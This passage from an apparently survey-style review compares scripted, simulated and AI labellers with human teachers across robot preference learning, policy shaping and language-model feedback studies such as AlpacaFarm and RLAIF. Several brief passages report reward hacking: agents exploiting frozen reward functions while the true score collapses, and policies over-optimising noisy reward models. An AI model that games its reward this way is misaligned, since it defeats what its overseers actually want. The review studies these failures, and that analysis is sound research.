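The grading favours the oracle because the task's reward formula both produced the oracle's labels and scored every policy. A policy trained on people's labels therefore lost marks for anything that people value but the formula omits. The scores of 0.61 and 0.96 for standing could mean that people taught the robot to stand badly, or in a way the formula doesn't reward. Metcalf and colleagues could have settled this by asking people to compare the finished policies, but they did not. The early advantage of people's labels is more convincing because it appeared despite this bias.

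The late gap could also have arisen, whatever the quality of the late labels, because the reward function stopped changing after the last round. The policy trained against it for another 310,000 steps, more than 60% of the run, and long-standing faults could have started to matter only then. Ibarz and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained new agents on frozen reward functions. In three games, the agents learned to exploit loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. With fresh labels during training, performance sometimes dipped, but no such failure lasted.

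The agreement figures somewhat support this second explanation. In the last two rounds, the crowd's agreement with the oracle fell for walking and rose slightly for standing and running, yet standing had the largest gap afterwards. If worsening labels were the main cause, standing should have had the smallest gap. Metcalf and colleagues could have separated the two causes by collecting labels for longer.

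The finding that label agreement isn't necessary for similar performance relies mostly on running, where 58% agreement led to return ratios of 1.01 and 0.96. Those ratios were measured after only 30,000 steps, when the reference policy had probably learned very little, since it is slow to learn running even with the true reward. The ratios may be near 1 only because all the policies were still about equally bad at running.

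The labels were also far more reliable than those in an ordinary dataset, because each was the majority vote of 50 people. Such a vote removes most random mistakes and leaves mainly the biases that many of the people share. Datasets with one answer per pair contain both kinds of error, so the results probably underestimate how far typical human labels differ from an oracle's.

A more serious limitation for research practice is that Metcalf and colleagues used only one learning method. The abstract concludes that the results "justify the use of synthetic labellers to develop and ablate" methods. Developing a method means comparing it with others, and a study of one method can't show whether people and oracles rank methods in the same order. For example, a new method that makes good use of ties would benefit from the crowd's labels, but an experiment with an oracle that never gives a tie would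 show no benefit. The paper's closing section is more cautious, saying that conclusions from synthetic labels are likely to hold until the final round of feedback, but that overall they may not generalise to people. This fits the data better, although even the claim about the earlier rounds is based on one method's performance.

### Several methods on the same labelled pairs

Two studies from 2023 compared several methods using both human and scripted labels. Both trained the policy offline, on a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, so people and a script could label exactly the same pairs. In the earlier experiments, the first labels changed the policy, which changed the clips the teachers saw next.

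*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested three kinds of reward function. The first scores each step separately. The second also uses the preceding steps. The third, their own Preference Transformer, does the same and learns how much weight to give each step in a segment. The tasks were guiding a four-legged robot through a maze, making one- and two-legged robots move forward, and lifting or moving objects with a robot arm.

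People and the scripted teacher often disagreed in all of these tasks, and the examples show why. In a maze, the person considered which way the robot was heading, which the script did not account for. In another pair, the script ranked the robot nearer the goal higher even though it had flipped over. In a walking task, the script did not account for a robot falling. A robot that is falling at the end of a three-second clip may still have moved a long way during the clip. A person can see what will happen next, which is one of the reasons given earlier for thinking that people judge more than the reward inside a segment.

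The table shows the average results. On the maze and movement tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For the arm, the table gives success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | Labels | Separate steps | With memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Script | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Moving forward | Script | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
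| Robot arm | Script | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The two simpler reward functions did worse with people's labels than with scripted ones in every group of tasks, while the Preference Transformer did about as well with either. Testing only with scripted labels would therefore have made the simpler methods look better than they are with people and understated the Preference Transformer's advantage. In the maze, its lead over the reward function with memory was 11 points with scripted labels and 25 with people's.

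In the maze and arm tasks, the three methods rank in the same order with scripted and human labels. In the forward-movement tasks, the reward function with memory leads with scripted labels and the Preference Transformer leads with human ones. This is only limited evidence that scripted labels can favour the wrong method, because the change comes from one of the four datasets in that group. On that dataset, a set of Hopper recordings, the reward function with memory fell from 86 to 39 when human labels replaced scripted ones, while the Preference Transformer rose from 39 to 69. The standard deviations were about 30 to 38 points over eight runs. On the other three datasets, the Preference Transformer has the best average with both kinds of label, by 93.8 to 85.5 with scripted labels and 88.6 to 81.8 with human ones.

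Kim and colleagues labelled the pairs themselves, arguing that control tasks need expert judges. Their instructions told the labeller to mark robots down for falling or moving away from the goal, which are behaviours their method was designed to detect. Their labels are probably cleaner than a crowd's would be, but they may also suit the Preference Transformer better.

In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) reused some of these human labels and added their own. Their method trains a policy directly from predicted preferences, without a reward function. They compared it with two versions of the Preference Transformer that learned rewards in the same way and differed only in the reinforcement-learning algorithm then applied, IQL or CQL. With human labels on six movement tasks, the new method averaged 78.8, the IQL version 67.8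 and the CQL version 62.2.

With scripted labels, the new method and the IQL version of the Preference Transformer scored about the same as they had with human labels, but the CQL version did much worse. This widened the gap between the two versions without changing the order of the three methods. A researcher with only the scripted results would have thought CQL a much poorer choice for learning from people than it was. The drop is more notable because the policies were graded on the task reward, which should have favoured the scripted labels. An and colleagues do not explain it. Since the two versions learn their rewards in the same way, the cause must involve how CQL uses rewards learned from scripted labels.

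An and colleagues also found a fault in the maze tests. The recorded behaviour came from robots sent to a new random goal each time, but the test always uses the same goal. A policy that best fits the recordings therefore sweeps through all the possible goals, while the test rewards going straight to the fixed one. When they corrected the test, the score of a policy trained by IQL with the true reward fell from 62.0 to 1.5 in one maze. They left the mazes out of their own comparison. The maze figures in the *Preference Transformer* study, which include its widest gaps between methods, therefore deserve less weight than those for the other tasks.

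Even without that fault, results vary a lot between laboratories. On another set of Hopper recordings, Kim and colleagues reported a score of 84.5 for the Preference Transformer with IQL and human labels, while An and colleagues got 59.7 with the same combination. This 25-point gap is larger than the 10-point gap Kim and colleagues found between scripted and human labels with the same method and recordings. When results vary this much between laboratories, only a large difference between human and scripted teachers would be noticeable in any one task.

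### Why label agreement and training outcome come apart

These experiments show no simple relation between how often a script agrees with people and how similar the resulting policies are. In the Atari experiments, a mistake rate of 5% to 10% coincided with clear failures in three games. In the first round of the crowd study, people and the oracle disagreed on 25% to 42% of pairs, and the policies trained by people performed better. In the forward-movement tasks, the Preference Transformer scored about as well with people's labels as with the true reward, although people often disagreed with the script.

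An invented example shows how this can happen. The formula gives a robot 6 points for walking fast, 5 for walking slowly, 1 for diving forward and landing on its face, and 0 for falling over on the spot. Of the 100 pairs the teachers see, 40 compare fast with slow walking, 4 compare fast walking with diving, and 56 compare walking with falling over.

Anna can't tell fast from slow walking, so she guesses on those pairs and agrees with the formula on the rest. She disagrees with it on about 20 pairs, so her agreement is 80%. Ben agrees with the formula except that he prefers a dive to a fast walk, perhaps because the robot covers more ground in the clip when it dives. He disagrees with it on four pairs, so his agreement is 96%.

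| Teacher | Agreement with the formula | Reward lost in wrong labels | Behaviour after training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 20 × 1 = 20 | Fast or slow walking | 5 or 6 |
| Ben | 96% | 4 × 5 = 20 | Diving | 1 |

Ben's labels agree with the formula far more often than Anna's but produce a much worse policy, because his mistake puts a bad behaviour at the top of the ranking and the policy then moves towards it. Adding up the reward lost through wrong labels doesn't reveal the problem either, because the two totals are equal. The Pong and Breakout raters were like Ben. Their liking for easy hits may have affected few labels, but it made dropping the ball worthwhile. The crowd's ties in the first round were more like Anna's guesses, except that an honest "equal" gives the learner better information than a guess.

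The Q\*bert results of Ibarz and colleagues also resemble Anna's case. Over short clips, the reward function trained by people missed fine differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while the one trained by the oracle captured them. Over 1,000 steps, both tracked the game score well. A script would have had to be less precise to agree with the raters on the short clips, and that would not have helped the agent.

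Some disagreements between people and the oracle improve the policy even when it is scored by the oracle's formula. When the game score stays at zero in both clips, the oracle rates them equal, but a person may see that one agent is getting closer to scoring. A measure of label agreement would count the person's answer as an error. In Enduro, the agent learned to overtake from answers of this kind.

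Agreement also depends on the stage of training. Ben agrees with the formula 96% of the time because dives are rare in the clips he sees. Once the robot has learned to dive, dives become common and agreement drops. An experimenter who measured agreement only at the start would miss this. New labels from someone who disliked dives could correct the fault, but more labels from Ben would reinforce it. To predict how well a scripted teacher will replace people, a researcher therefore needs people's judgements of the trained policy's final behaviour. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement in every round, but collected no labels on what their robots did in the last 310,000 steps, when the policies diverged.

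## Robot experiments repeated with a small group of people

Metcalf and colleagues could recruit 2,033 people because anyone can judge short clips online. In many robotics experiments, participants must stand next to a robot arm or walk in an exoskeleton, so researchers recruit far fewer. They usually first compare several methods of choosing questions on simulated users with known weights, so that a program can compute alignment or regret after every answer. They then repeat some of the comparison with a few people, typically between 3 and 30. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), pairs simulations with human experiments in this way for several methods.

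Nobody knows the participants' true weights, so the second step needs other measures, such as how well the learned reward function predicts participants' further answers or how highly they rate the robot's final behaviour. If the methods rank in the same order in both steps, the simulated users were good enough for choosing between those methods.

### A ranking that held on a golf task

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) modelled a user's reward with a Gaussian process instead of making the usual assumption that it is a weighted sum of features. A Gaussian process estimates a trajectory's reward from the rewards of similar trajectories, so it can represent a preference for a medium speed or angle. The researchers compared three learners: a Gaussian process with questions chosen to be informative, a Gaussian process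 with random questions, and a weighted sum with informative questions.

In simulated driving and ball-tossing tasks, the Gaussian process did better than the weighted-sum learner when the simulated user's reward was a quadratic function. When the reward was a weighted sum, the weighted-sum learner was faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Informative questions beat random ones, although this depended on the test set. A robot that moves at random mostly does nothing interesting, and a test set full of such trajectories can make random questions look as good as informative ones.

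Ten people then taught a robot arm to play a form of mini-golf. Each person gave each of eight targets a different score from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the targets and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each participant answered 15 questions for each learner and 5 random questions that tested its predictions, all in shuffled order. The robot then played the best shot according to each learner, and the participant rated it from 1 to 9.

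| Learner | Share of answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, informative questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, informative questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The Gaussian process with informative questions came first on both measures, as it had with the quadratic simulated users, and its leads were statistically significant. However, accuracy was measured on only 50 test answers, so 0.74 and 0.62 correspond to 37 and 31 correct predictions. The gap in ratings was much larger. Ratings also differed between the two weaker learners, which predicted equally well. One of them used a weighted sum of speed and angle, which always has its maximum at the edge of the robot's range, so it could rank many pairs correctly and still never aim at a target in the middle.

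Because of this limitation, the golf task was bound to favour the Gaussian process over the weighted sum whenever a participant liked a middle target. That win is therefore weak evidence about whether simulated users resemble people. Informative questions also beat random ones, which the task did not guarantee, so this is better evidence that a simulated result carried over to people.

### Qualities the simulation did not score

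A person who teaches a robot also has opinions about the teaching. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, compared three ways to pick the trajectories that a user ranks:

- The information-gain method picks very different trajectories, which are easy to tell apart but don't get better as the robot learns.
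- CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, samples near the trajectories that the user ranked highly. The options improve but can become too similar to compare.
- Their own method, CMA-ES-IG, samples in the same way and then picks options that differ from each other.

One hundred simulated users each did 30 rankings with every method. The measures were alignment and "quality", the average reward of the trajectories offered. Then 14 people taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to express emotions through gestures, spending five minutes on each method with each robot. They rated how easy the teaching was and how much the robot seemed to adapt, both from 0 to 8, and ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best).

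| Method | Alignment (simulated) | Quality (simulated) | Ease of use (people) | Perceived adaptation (people) | Overall rank (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.848 | −0.001 | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |
| CMA-ES | 0.834 | 0.688 | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.828 | 0.746 | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |

The simulated figures summarise all 30 rounds for users with eight features. Eight was the smallest number of features in the simulation and the closest to the four and six used with the real robots.

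The simulation did not score ease of use or perceived adaptation. Quality was a fair substitute for perceived adaptation, since ranking the methods by either gave the same order, which was also the participants' overall order. Ranking them by alignment with eight features gave the reverse order, so a researcher who looked only at that result would have had no reason to pick the method participants liked best. However, the differences in alignment were tiny, and CMA-ES-IG had the best alignment with 16 and 32 features. Neither simulated measure matched the order for ease of use, where information gain came second, though the only significant difference there was between CMA-ES-IG and CMA-ES.

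Dennler and colleagues didn't report how accurately each method had learned the participants' preferences, so the study doesn't test whether the simulated alignment scores hold for people. In a pilot study, people asked for a way to return to trajectories they had seen earlier, which simulated users don't need, and the researchers added a box where participants could keep a favourite.

### Giving participants a goal

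In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) told participants what to prefer so that the true reward would be known, as Knox and colleagues did in their grid world. The paper tests a method that designs both the trajectories in a question and the environment in which they take place. The method draws several candidate weight vectors, plans the best trajectory for each and looks for the most informative pair. It also searches for changes to the environment, such as a different surface on part of a route, that would make the question more informative.

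The experiments with ten simulated users compared CRED with seven alternatives, including versions of CRED with one part removed. The study with people included two of these alternatives, MBP and RR-DR. MBP plans for the average of the current candidate weights and adds some random exploration. RR-DR shows random movements in randomly altered environments.

The 25 participants answered six questions per task. In one task, a robot carried coffee across a cluttered table, and participants had to prefer routes that didn't pass over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads, and participants were also told that crossing grass might use more energy. The researchers chose weights to match these instructions and computed the correlation between the resulting rewards and those each method had learned.

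| Method | Median correlation, table task | Median correlation, delivery task |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| RR-DR | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MBP | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's leads were all significant except the one over RR-DR in the table task. In the delivery task, RR-DR trailed CRED, although it had kept up in simulation. Its random routes didn't have to reach the destination, which made them varied and informative, but participants found them harder to interpret. A simulated user computes the reward of an aimless route as easily as the reward of a sensible one. The small number of questions may also explain part of the difference from the simulation, since participants answered only six and CRED needed about 16 to converge in the simulated delivery task.

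Because the participants were given a goal, Tung and colleagues could use the same accuracy measure for people as for simulated users, which revealed the change in RR-DR's standing. But the experiment therefore didn't test the participants' own preferences. Someone who would rather protect their glasses than a laptop had to answer as if they didn't care. The study tests how well people can express a given preference through each method's questions, which is easier than working out what they want while they answer.

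The error is also hard to interpret, because the weights contain trade-offs that the instructions left open. In the delivery task, the robot loses 6 points per unit of distance on asphalt, 3 on grass and 1.1 on a paved path. Suppose it can take one unit of asphalt road or a grass route 2.5 times as long. It would lose 6 points on asphalt and 7.5 on grass, so the weights favor asphalt. A participant who follows the instruction to avoid asphalt would choose the grass and push the learned reward away from those weights. The correlation therefore reflects how people understood the instructions as well as how well the method learned.

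### An oracle that knew only one way to win

In the examples so far, people are the harder test. They can also be better teachers than the simulated user that replaced them, as happened with policy shaping. In this method, a teacher marks single actions as right or wrong, and the learner treats each mark as evidence about the action itself instead of as a reward to collect. If an action has received $\Delta$ more approvals than criticisms, the learner estimates the probability that it is good as

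$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

where $C$ is the assumed probability that a mark is correct. At $C = 0.7$, one approval gives 70% and two give 84%. The learner multiplies this estimate by the action's probability from its own trial and error, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method and tested it with a simulated oracle. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) repeated the test with 26 volunteers, using Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids a ghost. The oracle had learned one policy that always wins. It approved moves that matched this policy, criticised moves that differed and gave no feedback in situations it hadn't met. The volunteers and the oracle judged the same recorded moves, so differences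 in the learner's score came from their feedback. The researchers expected the oracle to do better than the volunteers.

| Teacher | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, instructed that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People, instructed that silence means criticism | 459 | 410 |

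The oracle raised the average score over 1,000 games by 18 points on each board, while people given no instructions about silence raised it by 36 points on one board and 59 on the other. Cederborg and colleagues found from the marks that the oracle had criticised winning moves because its own policy would have chosen different ones, whereas people could approve of several ways to win.

They calculated their margins of error from 780 training runs, but those runs came from only 26 teachers. If each teacher counts as one observation, the margins grow from about 1 and 4 points to about 6 and 22, still smaller than the respective gaps of 18 and 41 points between people and the oracle. The result is fairly solid for this oracle, but it doesn't apply to every scripted teacher, because one that compared the rewards of the two moves would not favor one winning route over another.

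People's advantage over the oracle also depended on the instructions. On average, people gave no mark for 30% of moves. When the instructions said that the learner would treat silence as approval, their advantage almost disappeared on board 2 and disappeared completely on board 3. To predict this, a simulation would have to model why people stay silent, and the oracle's silence had a different cause.

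Cederborg and colleagues tested only one teaching method, so their study can't show whether real and simulated users would rank methods the same way. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that policy shaping outperformed reward shaping, which treats feedback as extra reward, in the original tests with an oracle. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared several methods that learned from real people in Pac-Man. Methods that used feedback to change actions or policies were generally more efficient than those that used it to change rewards or estimated values, so policy shaping kept its advantage with people. People could again beat the simulated oracle, and the 2018 paper gives the same explanation.

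### When people try only one method

Many studies compare methods in simulation and then test only the best one with people. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) wanted to shorten the wait between questions. Choosing questions one at a time took 79 to 189 seconds of computing per question, depending on the task, while choosing ten at a time took about four to six seconds per question. However, the ten most informative questions tend to be nearly identical.

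They tried four ways to pick a varied batch of questions. Successive elimination did best on average in an artificial test task. It finds the two most similar candidate questions, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain. It clearly beat two of the other methods, but its advantage over the third was less certain.

Ten people then answered 150 questions, all chosen by successive elimination, in simulated driving and ball-tossing tasks. This shows that people can use the method, but not whether it is still the best of the four when people answer the questions. Bıyık and Sadigh present the study as a demonstration, based on the learned weights and the resulting behaviour, such as driving that they judged safe and sensible after 70 questions.

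The participants showed patterns that nobody had built into the simulated users. In the tossing task, some who wanted the ball in the green basket preferred a throw that went far to one that landed in the red basket, because they saw the long throw as an attempt at the green basket. This is in line with the view of Knox and colleagues that people judge decisions as well as outcomes. Others weren't sure how to compare throws that fell between the baskets, and the weights learned from their answers stayed more uncertain.

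Exoskeletons are a harder case because only the wearer can feel whether a gait is comfortable. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) presents COSPAR, a method developed for Atalante, a powered exoskeleton that helps people with impaired legs to walk. COSPAR picks gaits from a library, and wearers can say whether they liked the latest walk more or less than the one before. They can also suggest a change, such as a longer step.

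One simulated user preferred the gait that used the least energy on a simple two-legged robot. Others had preferences set by 100 randomly generated functions. None of them represented comfort, and Tucker and colleagues say that the relationship between gait parameters and what users like is not well understood. The simulation could therefore test how well COSPAR searches, but could not predict which gaits people would choose. Letting simulated users suggest improvements helped in every setting.

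Tucker and colleagues ran only COSPAR with people. Three wearers tried different step lengths, and after 20 trials, each ranked three gaits without knowing how the program rated them. Blind ranking is a good check when the true reward is unknown, but three people are very few. If they ranked the gaits at random, all three would put the program's favourite first in an average of one in 27 experiments. COSPAR found similar but distinct best step lengths for the three wearers. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, extended the method to many gait settings at once and again found that wearers' preferences differed.

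### How much a small study can settle

A study with ten participants can detect only large differences. Suppose a new method works better than an old one for 70% of people. If the researchers only count how many participants did better with each method, at least nine of the ten must favour the new one for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. This would happen in only about 15% of such studies. (The tests in the golf and CRED studies also use the size of each person's difference, which makes them more sensitive.) Finding no difference in a small study is therefore weak evidence that the methods perform equally, and when the difference is significant, the study's estimate of its size will often be too large.

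The participants also covered a narrow age range. They were 19 to 28 in the golf study, 19 to 32 in the assistive-robot study and 20 to 39 in the CRED study. Many people who need an assistive robot are much older.

Fatigue also limits the comparison, because people can't answer as many questions as simulated users. In the golf paper, simulated users answered up to 200 questions, while people answered 15 per learner. Simulated exoskeleton users completed 150 trials, while real wearers completed 20. A method that outperforms others only after 50 answers would look worse with people, even if the simulated users answered exactly as people do.

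In the golf, assistive-robot and CRED studies, the researchers' own method came first with people. The methods may have been good, but selective publication could also explain this pattern, because a paper whose new method won in simulation and lost with people would be harder to publish. The clearest change in ranking between simulation and people, the fall of RR-DR in the CRED study, made the new method look better.

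Choosing which methods people try adds another bias. Tung and colleagues left one variant out of the human study because it had done no better than MBP in simulation, and limited the study to three methods to avoid tiring participants. Those are sensible reasons, but researchers who select methods this way won't discover one that does badly in simulation but would suit people. They can discover only the opposite error, where a method does well in simulation and badly with people, as RR-DR did. Including a method that did poorly in simulation would be an easy way to check for the error they miss.

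## Language models in place of people who compare texts

A person can compare two chatbot answers on any screen, so researchers who work with text don't face the limits that keep robot studies small. They can also replace the person with a second language model, which reads both answers and picks the better one. This makes it practical to run a whole experiment twice, once with people and once with language models, and to compare several methods in both versions. Dubois and colleagues did this in 2023 with AlpacaFarm, the first full test of a simulated preference pipeline for language models.

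### How AlpacaFarm imitates a crowd

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small Meta model, on 10,000 example answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and annotators picked the better answer in each pair.

The simplest simulated annotator is a single prompt that gives GPT-4 the guidelines and a few worked examples. It agrees with people fairly often but is much more consistent than they are. Dubois and colleagues measured consistency by comparing one human answer with the majority vote of three other human answers on the same pair, and did the same with GPT-4's answers. The single answer differed from the vote on 35% of pairs for people and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt.

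To get closer to the human figure, they built their pool of 13 annotators. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differ in format and in the number of worked examples, and one GPT-4 annotator is told to favour long answers and another to favour short ones. Drawing annotators at random from this pool raised the figure to 26%, and most of the variation came from the different underlying models. The random label flips used for training raised it further to 43%, so the pool is more consistent than people before the flips are added and less consistent than people afterwards.

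An experiment in AlpacaFarm costs about $70 and takes hours, while the same experiment with human feedback costs about $3,150 and takes days. The paper advertises this difference in cost as a 45-fold saving. Part of the saving comes from the flipped labels, because a program can reverse a quarter of the labels by replacing half of them with coin tosses, which need no paid model calls.

### Agreement with people, and between people

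Without flips, the pool agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs. A fourth person agreed with that vote on 66%, and one of the single prompts agreed with it on 68%.

By this measure, a language model judges as well as another person. But the measure is lenient, because people disagree so often that a simulated annotator can match their agreement rate while making different mistakes. A stricter test compares the majority vote of four simulated annotations with that of four human ones, which removes much of the random error from both. The two votes differed on 35% to 38% of pairs.

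Two separate groups of four people would also disagree on some pairs. If raters answer independently and a single rater matches a vote 66% of the time, the two groups' votes would differ on between 28% and 34% of pairs. The simulated vote therefore matches a human vote slightly less often than a second human vote would.

The simulated annotators also share some human preferences. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. People preferred answers containing lists 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the simulated annotators.

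To choose their human raters, Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowd-workers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own judgements more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one worker, and deleted that person's labels, for agreeing with GPT-4 only about half the time. This was reasonable, because random clicking would also produce 50% agreement. But raters who have passed a check against GPT-4 are not a fully independent standard for judging it.

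### The same methods trained twice

The central test was whether simulated users rank methods as people do. Each method learned once from the noisy simulated labels, with the pool grading the result, and once from human labels, with people grading it. The grade was the win rate against Davinci003's answers on 805 instructions.

Four of the methods learn from comparisons:

- PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the model to earn a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
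- Best-of-n sampling picks from 1,024 answers.
- Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on answers that best-of-n sampling picked.
- Binary FeedME fine-tunes the model on the preferred answer in each pair and uses no reward function.

The table also includes two models trained only on example answers ("SFT", for supervised fine-tuning) and four that the researchers did not train.

| System | Win rate, simulated version (%) | Win rate, human version (%) |
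|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples (starting model) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B before fine-tuning | 11.3 | 6.5 |

The rankings by people and by simulated annotators have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The only differences are that people ranked PPO above ChatGPT and the starting model above the one trained on 52,000 examples, while the simulated annotators ranked both pairs the other way round.

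Dubois and colleagues don't consider either exception a major mistake. People's preference for PPO over ChatGPT was within the margin of error, but the simulated annotators put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead. The researchers also report that simulated annotators favour answers from the model they run on, which may partly explain the difference. Nine of the 13 simulated annotators run on GPT-4 or ChatGPT, and those two systems scored about 9 points higher with simulated annotators than with people. Rankings of methods that all start from the same model are less exposed to this bias than rankings of models from different companies.

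The 0.98 correlation is also high largely because some of the systems differ so widely in quality, such as GPT-4 and a model with no fine-tuning. Among the six systems that the researchers trained, the correlation is 0.94. Two of those six used no preference labels, so the source of the labels couldn't affect their training. That leaves four methods for the question the experiment was designed to answer. They ranked in the same order in both versions, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Two more methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning, did badly in simulation, and the researchers didn't test them with people. So, as in the robot studies, the experiment couldn't reveal a method that simulated users underrate.

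Simulation was less reliable for the size of the differences between methods than for their order. PPO scored about 10 points above the starting model in simulation and 11 points above it with human raters. Binary FeedME scored only 0.1 points below the starting model in simulation, but 6.4 points below it with human raters.

The best penalty for moving away from the starting model was ten times as strong with human labels (0.02) as with simulated ones (0.002). A researcher could therefore use AlpacaFarm to decide that PPO is worth trying with people, but would still have to tune it on human labels.

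### Why the simulated labels had to be noisy

Dubois and colleagues added noise to the pool's labels to reproduce over-optimisation. With human labels and human graders, the win rates of PPO and best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as optimisation went on. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern. Under labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate kept rising, even though that prompt agrees with people as often as the pool does. Taking the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than PPO, which contradicts the human results. A researcher who relied on that simulation would optimise for too long and choose the wrong method.

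Further tests showed that the flipped labels caused the fall, not the variety of annotators. The pool of 13 annotators showed no fall without flips, but the single GPT-4 prompt with 25% of its labels flipped showed one. The researchers had chosen 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced over-optimisation, so they had adjusted the simulation to reproduce the effect, and it did not predict it.

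Their explanation is that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward function, which is easier to exploit. The size of the effect is plausible, because a label that is wrong at random 25% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information, so 10,000 such labels carry about as much information as 1,900 error-free ones. Gao and colleagues found that reward functions trained on fewer comparisons are more prone to over-optimisation. They also found over-optimisation when a gold model supplied noise-free labels, in tests that selected the best of up to 60,000 answers. GPT-4's labels might therefore also have led to a fall if the optimisation had gone further.

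Adding noise to simulated labels makes the simulation more realistic but makes the labels worse for training. When people graded an AlpacaFarm PPO model trained on the noisy labels, its win rate was 43%, about the same as the starting model's 44%, although PPO had seemed to gain 10 points in simulation. Training on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt gave 50%, and training on human labels gave 55%. AlpacaFarm's ranking of methods did carry over to people, so a researcher could use it to choose a method and then retrain on human labels.

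### Training on AI labels instead of human ones

Developers often want the trained model itself, so they need to know how good a model trained on AI labels would be. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known direct comparison of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This is not the Lee who wrote B-Pref.

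PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, labelled pairs of texts from existing collections that had human labels. It wrote out its reasoning and then gave a probability for each option. It labelled every pair in both orders, and the program averaged the two results because language models tend to favour an option for its position. One reward function was trained on the human labels and another on the AI labels. Each was then used to train a copy of a much smaller model, and people judged the results.

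| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons with a model trained on human labels, people preferred the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. On harmlessness, the starting model scored 64%, and training on AI labels gave a better result than training on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining both kinds of label gave no improvement over human labels alone.

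The labelling model didn't have to be larger than the one it trained. With a labeller of the same size, people still preferred the trained summariser to the starting model 68% of the time. That rose to 74% when the same-size labeller replaced the reward function and scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. One likely reason is that a prompted model, unlike a fixed reward function, doesn't go out of date as the summariser changes.

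These results look better for AI labels than AlpacaFarm's, where GPT-4's labels led to a win rate 5 points below that of human labels. The choice of human labellers may explain part of the difference. In AlpacaFarm, the people who graded the answers came from the same crowd that labelled the training data, so training on human labels fitted the model to its graders' preferences. Lee and colleagues used human labels that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected earlier, so neither kind of label had this advantage.

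*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations to label training pairs. In one comparison judged by people, a model trained on these machine labels won 76.2% of the time against one trained on 50,000 original human labels. Machine labels can do better than the human labels they replace if the human labels are inconsistent and the classifier smooths this out. But the evidence is thin. Four annotators judged 250 pairs across six comparisons, or about 42 pairs per comparison, so the 76.2% corresponds to about 32 wins. The result also comes from one small model and one training method.

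*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue, but warns that a biased or overconfident AI judge changes what the model is trained to do. Human raters' tastes can do the same, and when the AI judge shares those tastes, their agreement can hide the problem. For example, training in AlpacaFarm made answers about twice as long, which both human and AI raters liked, but Dubois and colleagues found invented facts in the longer answers and couldn't tell whether accuracy had improved.

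### How the automatic judge has held up

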